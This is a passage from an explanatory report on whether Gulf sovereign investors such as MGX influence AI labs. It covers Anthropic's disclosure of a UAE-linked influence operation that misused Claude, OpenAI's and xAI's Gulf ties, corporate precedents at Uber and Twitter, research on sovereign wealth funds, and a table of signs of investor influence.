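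Anthropic declined to comment on the stake. The closest thing to a reply is in its own paper, published three weeks before the article. The company wrote that it focuses on the Chinese Communist Party because no other regime is as able to entrench authoritarian rule with frontier AI. China is also the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled labs working at the frontier, and the UAE is far behind it on both counts.

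This is a fair reason for writing a paper about China, but the omission is harder to defend because Anthropic also wrote that its concern is with "any powerful authoritarian political systems with access to frontier AI systems". The UAE may or may not be powerful enough to qualify, but its government is authoritarian and runs its permit service on OpenAI's models.

The omission is weak evidence that MGX influenced the paper. The paper doesn't discuss Russia or Iran either, and neither country owns any of Anthropic. The company's focus on China also predates the Gulf investments. In an October 2025 statement, Amodei described filling China's data centers with American chips as the real risk to American leadership in AI. Another critique, *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* from ChinAI, a newsletter about Chinese AI, blames conviction rather than money and compares the company's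 views on China to religious dogma.

Biddle's complaint is stronger as a point about disclosure. Anthropic was asking governments to trust companies like itself to keep AI out of authoritarian hands, and Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported MGX's latest purchase less than three weeks after the paper came out. Readers had good reason to want to know who owned the company, and the paper could have told them in one sentence.

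### The report on Emirati officials

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it had banned an account used for an influence operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the UAE has outlawed. The company linked the operation "with high confidence" to UAE government officials. A lab under Abu Dhabi's control would be expected to avoid such a disclosure.

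The person behind the account used Claude to run a persona called Deadshot. According to Anthropic, the operation:

- managed about 300 fake social media accounts
- created a front organization that copied the identity of a real Swiss one
- wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither mention the UAE
- compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, journalists, and UN experts who had criticized the UAE's conduct in Sudan

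The subject was highly sensitive because UN experts and others have accused the UAE of backing the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) noted that Abu Dhabi denies this. News organizations that follow the Gulf reported the story within a day. In Semafor, *Anthropic flags UAE-linked misuse of AI targeting the Muslim Brotherhood* (Sergie, 2026) summarized it for readers who do business in the region.

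Anthropic does not appear to have gone easier on the UAE than on other states. It put the UAE in the heading of the case, though it named no ministry or official, even though the operator's own instructions listed senior officials who were to receive the work. It was similarly unspecific in the Chinese cases, where it wrote only of "a municipal cyber police unit" and "a local state security bureau". It did name the Iranian propaganda institutions behind three other operations, probably because the operators had put those institutions' names on their documents.

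The same report is vaguer about another case, in which a surveillance company used Claude to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. Anthropic thought the company's customers were likely to be Arabic speakers in the Gulf but didn't name a country. It caught the operation at the pilot stage and may not have known which country they were in.

The disclosure is the best evidence so far that MGX's stake hasn't bought Anthropic's silence. It also didn't visibly damage the relationship. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that MGX bought more shares in the November listing, while a UAE delegation was seeking closer engagement with American companies. One disclosure can't rule out favors elsewhere, such as in a private contract. The disclosure also had some benefit for Anthropic, which wants a reputation for catching misuse and would have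 looked far worse if a rival had exposed the operation first.

### OpenAI's friendliness came before MGX's money

Altman spoke warmly of the UAE well before MGX bought shares in October 2024. On a visit to Abu Dhabi in June 2023 he praised the emirate for taking AI seriously before it was fashionable. In February 2024 he told a conference in Dubai that the UAE could be a place to test rules for AI on behalf of the world. OpenAI also partnered with G42 a year before MGX's first purchase.

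The friendship existed before the investment, so ownership can't have started it, but the prospect of money might have. Altman was looking for Gulf capital during those years, including for a plan to build chip factories, and the investor had good reason to expect friendly treatment as soon as he started fundraising in the region. This makes it hard to find a period before the investment when OpenAI was free of possible influence.

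A change in policy after the investment would be more useful evidence, and there is one possible example. In March 2025, five months after MGX first invested, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to let more countries into the most favored tier of the chip export rule if they committed to using AI in democratic ways. This would have helped the UAE if it could meet that condition. But Microsoft and Nvidia also wanted looser rules, and looser rules would help OpenAI gain customers in any country. The condition about democracy also makes it less likely that the request was meant as a favor to the UAE, which is an absolute monarchy.

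Altman's behavior toward Saudi Arabia changed more clearly. In October 2018, after the journalist Jamal Khashoggi disappeared, he suspended his role as an adviser to Neom, the crown prince's planned desert city. By May 2025 he was in Riyadh with Trump. But many other American executives also returned over those seven years, and no Saudi state fund is among OpenAI's announced investors.

The version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government and the four Abu Dhabi agreements signed during OpenAI's autumn fundraising are better candidates because they concern the investor's own state and products. But countries with no stake in OpenAI can also get a local version, so the Emirati one would need softer rules than the others to come close to the standard. OpenAI also publishes reports on misuse of its models, so a case that named Emirati officials would count in OpenAI's favor, as it does for Anthropic.

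### xAI and Musk's other Saudi ties

Musk's question to Prince Alwaleed about press freedom in April 2022 is the sharpest public remark the head of any of the three labs has made to a Gulf investor. He hasn't campaigned on the subject since. In 2023 a Saudi court sentenced Muhammad al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over posts on X and YouTube. An appeal court overturned the death sentence, and al-Ghamdi later received 30 years in prison. Musk calls himself a defender of free speech, but he made no public effort for al-Ghamdi comparable to his fight with Brazil's Supreme Court in 2024.

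Musk's silence about the Saudi case is more telling than ordinary silence because he attacks other governments, such as Brazil's, over speech on his platform. But Brazil ordered X itself to block accounts and then shut the site down for more than a month, which gave him a direct business reason to object, whereas the Saudi court punished a user.

Even if Musk was holding back, xAI's investors might not be the reason. In 2018 he hoped the Saudi state fund would help take Tesla private, and in May 2025 he thanked Saudi Arabia for approving his satellite internet service, Starlink, for ships and aircraft. Because he has had several interests in the country, outsiders can't tell which of them, if any, affected what he said. They also can't tell which, if any, influenced xAI's agreement to offer Grok across Saudi Arabia, which came before Humain bought its shares in xAI.

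### Uber and the Khashoggi killing

Uber offers the clearest public example of a chief executive excusing the conduct of an investor's government. In June 2016, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund invested $3.5 billion in Uber at a valuation of about $62.5 billion, for roughly 5.6% of the company. The fund's head, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, joined the board.

In a November 2019 interview with Axios, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, called the killing of Khashoggi a serious mistake and compared it to Uber's mistakes with self-driving cars, one of which had killed a pedestrian. He suggested people who make mistakes can be forgiven. Within about an hour he told Axios he regretted his words, and he later publicly called the murder reprehensible.

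The remark came after the investment and favored the investor's state. Khosrowshahi probably wouldn't have said it about a government with no seat on his board. But nothing shows that Al-Rumayyan asked him to say it. The interviewer had raised Al-Rumayyan's place on the board, and Khosrowshahi was defending a colleague, apparently out of goodwill.

Khosrowshahi's earlier conduct also counts against the idea that the Saudi fund simply controlled him. In October 2018, he withdrew from the fund's investment conference because of the reports about Khashoggi, even though Al-Rumayyan had been a director for more than two years. Public attention seems to have influenced him more than the shareholding both times. Such attention would probably restrain a lab's chief executive too, but only on subjects the public hears about.

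### Twitter's Saudi shareholder and its Saudi spies

Prince Alwaleed and Kingdom Holding first invested $300 million in Twitter in 2011 and owned about 5% of the company by 2015. Twitter still suspended the account of Saud al-Qahtani, a former adviser to the crown prince, in September 2019, and in December it removed 5,929 accounts it tied to a Saudi state-backed manipulation campaign. Like Anthropic's disclosure about the UAE, these decisions are good evidence that a large Gulf shareholder didn't control how the company treated his country's government.

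Saudi officials did infiltrate Twitter in those years, but they did so by recruiting its employees. American prosecutors say that an engineer named Ali Alzabarah looked up data from more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, including those of Saudi dissidents, and then fled to Saudi Arabia. In 2022 a jury convicted his former colleague Ahmad Abouammo of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent.

No public evidence connects the spy case to Alwaleed's shares, though people sometimes cite it as an example of what Saudi shareholders can do. If anything, it shows that owning 5% of the company didn't provide access to private data, since the officials had to bribe staff to get it.

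### What research on sovereign funds has found

Financial economists have studied hundreds of sovereign fund purchases, mostly by measuring how share prices react. In an event study, researchers compare a company's return around the announcement of a purchase with the return they would have expected given the wider market. The difference, called the abnormal return, shows whether investors think the news makes the company more or less valuable.

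Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson (2015), in *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount*, compared 1,018 purchases by sovereign funds between 1980 and 2012 with 5,975 by private financial investors. Share prices rose by about 1% when a sovereign fund bought in and by about 5% when a private investor did. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the companies and deals. Over the next three years, the companies sovereign funds had bought into also had falling returns on assets and slower sales growth.

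The discount was larger when the fund took a board seat and when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. That pattern fits political interference. It could also mean that shareholders expected foreign state funds to avoid challenging bad managers for fear of a political fight, but that explanation fits the board-seat result less well.

Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010) found more direct signs of activity in *Firm Values and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments*. Share prices rose by about 1.5% after the 227 purchases they studied and fell by about 1.4% after the 47 sales. Slightly more than half of the companies later had at least one event that might show the fund monitoring or influencing them, such as a change in management or a favorable dealing with the fund's home government.

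That measure is broad. OpenAI's agreements with Abu Dhabi would probably count, even if MGX had nothing to do with them. So the finding shows that companies that sovereign funds invest in often have dealings that could reflect influence, not that the funds caused half of those dealings.

*Friends or Foes?* (Kotter and Lel, 2011), which covers 417 investments, is more reassuring. Kotter and Lel found that share prices rose when the investments were announced, but that the funds had no substantial long-run effect on the companies' performance or governance. They concluded that sovereign funds resemble passive institutional investors.

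Who runs a sovereign fund seems to affect how it invests. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) examined 2,662 investments by 29 funds. Funds with politicians in their management were more likely to invest at home, and the industries they chose tended to lose value relative to earnings afterwards. MGX belongs in that group because its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, although it invests mostly abroad.

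Newer work focuses on which companies the funds choose. Calluzzo, Dong and Godsell (2017), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments and the US Political Process*, found that American companies active in campaign finance attracted more sovereign investment. In *The Global Sustainability Footprint of Sovereign Wealth Funds*, Liang and Renneboog (2020) found that funds tended to invest in companies that already had good or improving environmental and social scores. Similar selection could mislead someone studying AI labs. If MGX prefers labs that already want to work with Abu Dhabi, the labs it invests in will look friendlier than the others even if it never asks them for anything.

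These results apply only partly to the labs. The researchers studied listed companies, many of them banks and energy firms, and measured profits and share prices. None measured whether a company's political statements changed, which is the main worry about an AI lab. Their averages also combine funds as different as Norway's, which parliament oversees, and those of absolute monarchies.

The finding about board seats probably transfers best to AI labs, because it concerns how a fund takes part in a company instead of what the company sells. It suggests that MGX's lack of a director at any of the three labs is worth keeping. The comparison should get easier now that Anthropic and SpaceX have public share prices, because researchers can run the same tests on them.

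### Signs to watch for

None of these signs would prove influence by itself. Each is stronger evidence if the lab treats an investor's state differently from a similar state with no stake in the lab.

| Sign | Where to look | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A national version of a chatbot gives softer answers about an investor's government | Ask it and other national versions the same questions, many times | Local law, poor translation or ordinary variation between answers |
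| A lab stops naming an investor's state in reports on misuse, or gives less detail than for others | Compare successive reports by country | The lab found no new cases, or couldn't tell who was responsible |
| A lab drops a policy that an investor's state disliked, such as opposition to Gulf data centers | Lobbying records, public comments and executives' essays | American policy changed, or companies without Gulf investors moved too |
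| An investor's government gets an exception to the usage rules | Published contracts, rule changes and leaks | Other governments got the same exception |
| A fund gains a director, an observer or a side agreement | Stock market filings; for OpenAI, its listing documents | Every large investor in the round got the same right |
| A lab signs a state contract while the same state's fund is deciding whether to invest | Dates of contracts and funding rounds | Talks began long before, or the fund invests so often that every contract falls near a purchase |
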